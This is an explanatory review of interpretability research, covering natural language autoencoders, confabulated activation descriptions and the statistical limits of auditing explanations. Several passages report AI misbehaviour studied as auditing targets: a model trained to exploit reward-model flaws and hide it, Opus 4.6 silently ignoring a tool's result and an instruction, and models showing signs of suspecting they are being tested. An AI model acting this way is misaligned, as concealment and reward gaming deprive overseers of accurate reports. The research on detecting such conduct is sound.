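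A probe may still be correct even if it does no better on the trained model than on random networks. A word's identity reveals a lot about its part of speech, and that information survives random layers. The test separates what training added from what was already in the input, and researchers can choose which parts of the model to randomize depending on which parts they want to test. In the paper's experiment on place names, for example, the researchers kept a Pythia model's trained embeddings and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone predicted much of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude ($R^2$ of about 0.45). Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly. So the trained layers added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

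Beating random networks still leaves the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, since a trained network can have many explanations that all do so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also asks whether the evidence singles out one. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that answers questions $q$ about the network, and measures its average error:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q))\big]$$

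Here $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the true answer for the network, $S_e(q)$ is the answer derived from the explanation, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\mu$ determines which questions count. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate explanation has the lowest error.

The paper illustrates this with a network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two internal values, $A$ and $B$. It outputs 1 if either value is 1. A researcher tests three possible circuits by setting everything outside each one to 0.

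| Circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs | Correct after setting $A$ to 1 | Correct after setting $B$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | yes | yes | no |
| $B$ only | yes | no | yes |
| $A$ and $B$ | yes | yes | yes |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the network's output perfectly. Preferring the simplest would rule out the correct circuit, which includes both $A$ and $B$, and leave a tie between the other two. This is a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's proposal to choose between explanations partly by their simplicity. Testing what happens when $A$ or $B$ is set to 1 rules out the two incorrect circuits. A researcher who had tested only ordinary inputs could honestly report only that either route is enough to produce the output and that the evidence does not show which the network uses.

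Adding interventions can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly, so it is a sensible approach to networks with redundant routes. It does not help if the explanations themselves are too flexible, as in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The remedy there is to restrict the kinds of explanation allowed and state that restriction as an assumption. In the example with $A$ and $B$, the researcher knew which two values to change. But a language model may have redundant routes that operate only in certain contexts, and nobody yet has a general way to find the interventions that would distinguish them.

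## Turning a model's activations into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short paragraphs of English, which takes an investigator far less work than tracing a circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presented the method and described its use in auditing Anthropic's models before their release. Training rewards descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation. A false description can also make this possible, so the text may not be an accurate record of the model's reasoning, though a reader could easily take it for one.

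### How the two models work together

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

The verbalizer's fixed prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The software replaces the token's embedding with a rescaled copy of the activation $h$, and the verbalizer then writes its description. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into the estimate $\hat h$.

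Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2\big]$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure that researchers use for sparse autoencoders:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\big[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\big]}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, and all activations are first scaled to length 1. If $h=(1,0)$ and $\hat h=(0.8,0.6)$, the squared error is $0.04+0.36=0.4$. If the activations averaged to zero, guessing the average would give a squared error of 1, and an NLA with an average squared error of 0.4 would have an FVE of 0.6.

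The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small reconstruction error.

Unmodified copies of the model can't begin this training because they have never received an activation in place of a word and respond with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave them a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. Claude saw only the text, so its answers were guesses about the model. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's answer. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

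A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from Claude. In simplified form, the verbalizer's training maximizes

$$-\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(V\,\Vert\,V_0)$$

where $V$ is the verbalizer's current distribution over words, $V_0$ is its distribution after the warm start, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart they are. Without such a restraint, the two models could develop a private code that no person could read. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English, and the reconstruction objective does not.

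The objective also doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Suppose the verbalizer names a particular Korean king whenever a text is about his dynasty, even if the text never mentions him. The reconstructor can learn that the king's name means "a text about this dynasty" and rebuild the activation well, so the false statement earns a high reward.

### Anthropic's tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

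They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally chose the rhyme "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, took the difference $\Delta$ between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

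$$h\;\rightarrow\;h+\alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited text. This did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse", using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the model's plan.

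In another experiment, the system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting difference to the activation of one token in the prompt. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

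The audits provide some of the best evidence that NLAs are useful. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

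In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this, as features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for 92.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA would help an automated auditor. Other researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, reports that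 without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

### How often the descriptions are false

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. In the poetry experiment, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and corroborating findings with other methods before fully trusting them.

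*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. For all four NLAs, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. The descriptions were still informative enough that the same language model, given only a description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

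The evidence is mixed on whether training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between FVE and a combined index of these faults was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. Because both rose during the same training runs, the correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more false claims, but they do show that a rising FVE doesn't guarantee accuracy.

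These error rates concern claims about the text, which a judge can check. A claim that the text doesn't support might still describe something in the activation, such as the model's wrong guess about the next sentence. A description could also get every fact about the text right but be wrong about how the model was using them.

### Starting from false descriptions

A 2026 experiment tested how much it matters whether the warm-start descriptions are true. The researchers used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For the control NLA, Claude wrote its usual descriptions. For the other, the researchers told Claude to identify the relevant features and then replace them with related nonsense. Another Claude model then judged the finished NLAs' claims on 1,000 new texts.

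| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions ended with almost the same FVE as the control, although the judge found 99.3% of that NLA's claims implausible. FVE alone therefore gave little reason to prefer the control. Reinforcement learning did not correct the effect of the false descriptions, and it also made the control's claims less plausible.

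One likely reason is that the last part of a description carries most of the information. Claude normally ends by describing the final word or fragment of the text, and it almost always quoted this correctly even when told to write nonsense. For example, one passage about exercise equipment broke off at "exer". Both NLAs identified that fragment, but the one with the false start described the passage as a book. Another NLA, trained with only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims might also have helped, since they often stayed close to the subject of the text and the reconstructor could have learned the pattern.

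Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for a different model, Qwen3-8B, on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA they were studying. Much of a high FVE may therefore come from information that anyone could copy from the end of the input.

The false-start experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's configuration. Larger models might behave differently. The experiment's control was also much less accurate than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, for which 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible. Yet the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) than the Qwen control, which is another sign that FVE is a poor guide to accuracy.

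Training did remove a different kind of contamination from NLA explanations. The researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, and the verbalizer learned to repeat it, but the sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. Training puts no comparable pressure on a false statement that varies with the activation in a way that helps the reconstructor.

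### Attempts to reduce false claims

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score each description for accuracy against the text and several sampled continuations, and added this score to the reward. When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vaguer. For an announcement about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with the accuracy reward described an academic event, probably at a university.

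Adding the reward only for a final 50 steps, after 500 steps of normal training, worked better. Accuracy improved substantially and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. A more basic limit is that claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward, because the judge could not check them. The reward therefore does not directly train the NLA to be accurate in the claims where an auditor most needs accuracy.

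Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task itself. For activations of length 1, the smallest possible average error for a given description is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb E\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2\big]=2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

where $H$ is an activation that fits the description, $u$ is the reconstruction, and $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit. Descriptions with the same $\lVert\mu\rVert$ therefore earn the same reward, even if some narrow down the possibilities more than others. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, as do all four directions. The error stays at 2, so a true and informative description earns nothing extra.

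Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" settles the matter and the description earns a reward. On all three models, fewer claims lacked support:

| Model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
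| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

*Percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.*

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions, but most of their claims still had no support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward does not guarantee that the descriptions are faithful to the model's mechanism. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead trains the model under study so that people can check explanations of its activations. It judges each claim separately, by whether the claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. This training would not help with a model that its developer has already trained and released.

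### The input, the model and the describer

Even a true description of a model's activations may reveal nothing about the model beyond what its input already contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Both insert a model's activations into a second language model, which then answers questions about them. The questions were about facts connected with the input, such as a country's currency. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave a language model only the input text and the question.

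| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, using LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activations, using Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

*Average accuracy over six kinds of question.*

The model given only the input text matched or beat both methods on average. Success on these questions therefore can't show that a description contains privileged information, meaning information available from the activations but not from the inputs and outputs.

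Li and colleagues then trained models on invented people to test whether descriptions reflected the knowledge of the model under study or of the model describing it. In one version, the people's attributes fitted stereotypes about their names, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes and trained a new model on them, LIT's accuracy for countries fell to 3%. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although the model under study had learned the answers. The describing model's correct answers had apparently come from its own knowledge.

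They also did the reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the describing model instead of the model under study. A faithful description would have contained none of those facts, but the two methods gave the expected answers between 12% and 50% of the time. Some of these could have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the made-up words must have come from the describing model.

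The same concern applies to Anthropic's auditing experiment, although Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. The experiment's verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the supposed flaws in reward models. When a description mentioned those flaws, the information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights. This may not matter much for the auditor's purpose, because the copy's knowledge is also the model's, but it matters for the claim that the model was using that knowledge when it put chocolate in a recipe.

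Other experiments avoid this ambiguity by changing the model after training its NLA. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. NLAs trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. Because they were not trained on the altered models, information about which word was secret could not have come from the NLAs' weights, but it might have come from the hints in the text.

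In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference between an altered model's activations and the original's. This revealed the secret word for most of the models tested. If both models read the same text, subtracting one activation from the other should remove much of the information about that text, so the result is better evidence that an NLA can describe what training changed.

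Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions can also contain information that a model doesn't readily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period in which a book was written. Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model could have got this information without access to Qwen's activations.

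NLAs have done less well at showing why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked a wrong option, and selected cases where it answered wrongly. They then used the NLA's descriptions to try to predict whether the answer would have changed without the mark. Performance did not improve after the first 100 training steps or with any of their changes to the method. They also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better verbalizer would not help, and rerunning the model with the edited prompt would still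 be the better test.

### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the claim about the model's decision with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new wording changes the reconstruction.

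The same problem could arise with a language model that handles loan applications. Suppose it refuses an applicant from postcode A with an income of 20,000, and the activation contains both facts. Two descriptions could mention both facts, but one attributes the refusal to the low income and the other to the postcode. The reconstructor might rebuild the activation equally well from either, although only one gives the real reason.

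This argument is convincing about the reconstruction score. Anthropic's results from deleting claims don't refute it, because all the deleted claims were about the input text. Šekrst and Geld add that false claims related to the text affected the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth.

The editing experiments are a better answer because they measure the model's behaviour. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" is the weaker case, since the added vector might make words about mice more likely whether or not the original activation contained a plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognize this and put more weight on changing "rewarded" to "penalized". That edit doesn't specify whether odd or even answers are desired, but it still made odd answers more common, which they take as evidence that the description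 captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may act like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

Their reply is a good reason to avoid the word "belief", but the experiment supports more than identification. The description implied that information about the reward affected the model's choice, and changing that information shifted the choice in the predicted direction. A description that attributed the even number to a fondness for 42 would not have predicted this. As with the swap of Texas for California, it is uncertain how much the original state contributed. Replacing the whole activation failed to change Opus 4.6's rhyme, which is a reason for caution.

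Šekrst and Geld also object to how Anthropic used NLAs to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion on 26% of coding benchmark problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The rate fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic and rose when they added a vector associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state follows these changes, but it might represent the prompt's artificial style rather than a belief about being tested, and none of the three comparisons distinguishes between the two.

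They conclude that independent checks are missing in the cases where auditors most need them, such as hidden goals and deliberate deception. That seems slightly too strong, since their own proposal would provide a partial check. They suggest editing one claim in a description and passing both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score gives the claim no support, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This can test a claim about what a state does even when nobody can observe the model's beliefs. However, a negative result would be hard to interpret, because the rabbit edit failed about half the time.

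### Anthropic's plans for monitoring

In May 2026 Anthropic thought NLAs took too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so someone reading its written reasoning could miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor a model's activations directly. The team has also put considerable work into investigating incidents in which Claude models behaved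 badly, which often depends on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

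## What decisions and explanations alone can verify

Most people who receive an explanation have no access to the model behind it. A consumer group that collects refusal letters on their behalf has only a list of cases:

$$(x_1,f(x_1),e_1),\;\dots,\;(x_n,f(x_n),e_n)$$

Here $x_i$ stands for an applicant's details, $f(x_i)$ for the decision and $e_i$ for its explanation. The auditor has output-only access and can't see the weights, activations or training data. Providers can issue misleading explanations, so the auditor can't simply trust $e_i$, but can compare the cases with one another.

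### A single letter

Researchers proved in 2020 that one decision and its explanation can never expose a false explanation. They treated an explanation as a general rule, so "Declined because income is below 30" means that the lender declines everyone with an income below 30. An applicant can check that their income is below 30 and that the lender declined them, but both can be true even if the lender's model ignores income.

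A single refusal letter is always consistent with some model that follows the stated rule and uses only features the lender may lawfully use. Suppose those features can take $N$ combinations of values. A model that uses only them makes a yes-or-no decision for each combination, so there are $2^N$ such models, and exactly half of them decline the applicant. One of these declines everybody, and so follows any rule of the form "declined because...".

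### Contradictions between cases

A decision in one case can contradict the explanation given in another. Model 2, from the earlier loan example, approves everyone in postcode B and declines everyone else. Suppose the lender writes to an applicant from postcode A with an income of 20, saying that their income was too low. If the lender also approves someone from postcode B with the same income, the rule in the letter is false. The four applicants in the example included no such pair.

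More generally, let $x_\ell$ be the features that the lender admits to using and $x_d$ the rest. The auditor looks for two applicants with

$$x_\ell=x'_\ell\quad\text{and}\quad f(x)\neq f(x')$$

If the decisions depend on $x_d$, at least one such pair must exist, because otherwise $x_\ell$ alone would determine every decision. Finding one proves that the decisions depend on $x_d$, provided that the lender did not change its model between the two decisions. Failing to find one proves much less, because in the worst case the auditor would have to try every possible input to rule one out.

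The same researchers measured how hard the search is in practice. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify credit risk from the records of 1,000 German bank customers, with 24 features each. For each of 50 customers, they replaced four features (employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status) with those of the other 49 in turn and ran the networks again. Replacing all four features changed the classification in 4.25% of cases, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

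If each pair has a probability $p$ of revealing a contradiction, the probability of finding at least one in $n$ independent pairs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Reaching 99% takes 107 pairs at a rate of 4.25% and 1,704 at 0.27%. The researchers' estimates were higher, at 160 and 2,555, perhaps because the rate varied between networks. Someone who can invent the second customer can manage that many pairs, but an auditor with only real letters has to find, for each pair, two real people who match on the other 20 features.

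A looser comparison does not require matching people. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures consistency, the share of people with the same explanation who also got the same decision. The number of cases needed to estimate this share to within $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. By a standard bound, 738 cases are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But all 738 must have the same explanation. If only one applicant in a thousand receives that explanation, the auditor needs about 738,000 letters.

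Comparing cases also misses explanations that are true but selective. A lender might tell an applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that living in postcode B would have too. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call such an explanation cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher by the provider's real criterion, such as changing the fewest features. Finding one better alternative proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out can require checking every alternative. An auditor who has only the issued explanations doesn't know what the alternatives were, and Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in almost all realistic settings.

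Even an auditor with the provider's code could fail to notice that the provider had withheld better explanations. In one example, based on census records, the explanations for the first 10 people were all as good as the best available by the stated criterion, but the provider had withheld a better one for 8 of the first 100.

### Testing a rule on the people it covers

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) derives how many cases an auditor needs to estimate how often explanations are wrong. It treats a local explanation for an input $x$ as a region $R_x$ that contains $x$ and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to give the model's decisions throughout the region. For "Declined because income is below 30", the region is everyone with an income below 30, and the rule is to decline them all. For a gradient-based explanation, the region is a small ball around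 $x$, and the rule is a straight boundary through it.

The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\;\big|\;x'\in R_x\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the population of applicants. If the lender approves 15% of people with incomes below 30, the local loss of that explanation is 0.15. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$, and the explainability loss is the share of applicants whose explanations reach or exceed it:

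$$L_\gamma=\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[L(x)\ge\gamma\big]$$

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average, which could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

The number of cases required depends mostly on the locality $\lambda$, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains. A region that contains only the applicant has a local loss of zero, because the rule repeats the decision, but it gives the auditor nobody else to test the rule on. Seeing 100 applicants from a region that holds a share $\lambda$ of the population takes about $100/\lambda$ cases on average, which is 1,000 cases if the region holds a tenth of the population and 100 million if it holds a millionth.

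Their auditing procedure splits the cases into two groups. It takes each explanation in the first group, finds the people in the second group who fall inside its region, and skips the explanation if there are too few. Otherwise it counts how often the rule gets their decisions wrong. The final estimate is the share of tested explanations whose error rate exceeds $\gamma$. Ignoring logarithms, the procedure needs at most about

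$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, where $\epsilon_1$ is the leeway around the tolerance and $\epsilon_2$ is the permitted error in the final estimate.

The proof gives the full formula, with $\delta$ as the permitted probability of failure:

$$n=\frac{61}{\epsilon_2^2}\ln\frac{12}{\delta}+\frac{K}{2\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}\,\ln\frac{44K}{\epsilon_2\delta\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2},\qquad K=\ln\frac{176}{\epsilon_2\delta}$$

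An undemanding audit might use $\gamma=0.2$, $\epsilon_1=0.5$, $\epsilon_2=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. It must distinguish explanations that are wrong for more than 30% of their region from those wrong for less than 10%, and may classify those in between either way. With these values, the formula gives about $33{,}400+8{,}400/\lambda$.

| Smallest region's share of the population | Cases that guarantee a good estimate |
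|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 117,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.4 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.4 billion |

These numbers are enough for any model and any set of explanations with that locality, so a particular audit could succeed with far fewer.

A lower bound rules out any procedure that escapes the dependence on $\lambda$. For almost any population and any auditing procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations with locality $\lambda$ for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if the auditor has no more than

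$$\frac{c_0}{\max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)\;\lambda^{\,1-c_1\max(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2)}}$$

cases. The constants $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the same for every problem. When the permitted errors are small, the exponent is close to 1, and the data needed grows roughly as $1/\lambda$.

In the worst case, an auditor needs several people in the same region, and cannot make up for having only one or two per region by combining the weak evidence from many regions. The proof constructs models for which a few cases per region carry no information about how many explanations are bad. Real models may be easier to audit.

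### Regions that contain almost nobody

How small $\lambda$ is depends on the model and the type of explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which $\lambda$ has to be tiny. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, a third on each. The model outputs "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. An explanation is a ball and a straight boundary meant to separate "yes" from "no" inside the ball.

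A large ball takes in so much of the spheres' curvature that no straight boundary works. In a small enough ball, the spheres look like parallel sheets, but the ball contains very little data. For any point on the outer sphere and any $d$ of at least 5, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its ball, or the ball contains at most a share

$$3^{\,1-d}$$

of all the data. With 10 features this is 1 in 19,683, and with 20 features it is about 1 in 1.2 billion. Finding 100 cases in such a region would take about 2 million cases with 10 features and 116 billion with 20, which is many times the number of people alive.

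With 10 features, the radii of the middle and outer spheres in this example differ by about 3 parts in a million, so it is unclear how well the example applies to loan applications. The difficulty also comes from requiring straight boundaries. The explanation "no, because the distance from the centre is 1" is accurate everywhere and its region covers all the data, so an auditor could test it with a modest sample.

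Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real explanations of images to be extremely local too, because a saliency map for one photograph gives little information about any other. This is plausible, but they base it on published examples and do not measure $\lambda$. They accept that Anchors, a method that gives rules such as "income below 30 and debts above 10", can be auditable for tables with few features. Their conclusion that groups of users are "never in the position to audit explanations" therefore seems too strong for a lender whose letters give broad rules. It is much more convincing when each explanation applies to almost nobody but the person who received it.

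The framework doesn't cover some common explanations. SHAP scores come with neither a region nor a rule, so there is no local loss to estimate. Gradient methods imply a rule, but the recipient of a saliency map usually doesn't learn the region where that rule is meant to apply. The auditor in this framework also receives a random sample of cases and can't choose which applicants to ask about.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a low explainability loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. In the loan example, the income rule has a local loss of zero even when the lender runs model 2, as long as income and postcode divide the applicants the same way.

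### True explanations of complicated models

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) examines how much the auditor could learn about the model's other decisions if every explanation were known to be correct. Its framework covers SHAP.

They start with the set $\mathcal F$ of models that the auditor considers possible. The decision on $x_0$ reduces it to the models that agree with that decision, and the explanation reduces it further:

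$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the decision alone left open. An explanation that eliminates a few models is still uninformative if the remaining ones can produce every pattern on any random sample. For example, if the auditor knows that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole model. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient at $x_0$ rules out no outputs at other inputs, because the function can bend arbitrarily close to $x_0$.

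The other methods follow the same pattern:

| Explanation | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | uninformative | informative |
| A rule that holds for most of its region | uninformative | informative |
| A rule that holds for all of its region | informative | informative |
| Some input with the opposite decision | uninformative | informative |

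SHAP scores fail for deep trees because they depend only on the average output and on outputs for inputs that share a feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can isolate any applicants who share no feature value with $x_0$ in tiny regions and alter their outputs without changing the scores. A tree of limited depth cannot do this because a depth of $K$ allows at most $2^K$ different outputs, or 8 for a depth of 3.

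An input with the opposite decision becomes informative for deep trees too if the provider guarantees that it is the nearest such input, because every closer input must then have the original decision. Günther and colleagues note that practical methods search for a close input and can't guarantee that it is the nearest. They also prove that uninformative explanations remain uninformative when any finite number of them are pooled, though the proof does not cover rules whose regions overlap.

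In these results, an explanation counts only if it rules out some behaviour with certainty. By this strict standard, we can infer nothing about the decision on the next applicant, even from a thousand earlier decisions, if the model could be a tree of any depth. Statisticians accept conclusions that are very probably right, and Günther and colleagues leave a version of their theory that does the same to future work. They are still right that the recipient learns more from an explanation when they also know that the model is simple.

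### An auditor who chooses the inputs

An auditor who can submit invented cases is in a much stronger position. They can change one feature at a time, as in the earlier tests, or submit hundreds of cases from the same small region without waiting for real applicants. They also don't need the provider's explanations.

In November 2026, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well a language model could do this. They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models that predicted either death within six months or death or dependency at six months. They included logistic regressions, neural networks and two kinds of model built from decision trees. Each model produced log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a risk $p$, and Liu and Yang planted a flaw by adding a term:

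$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

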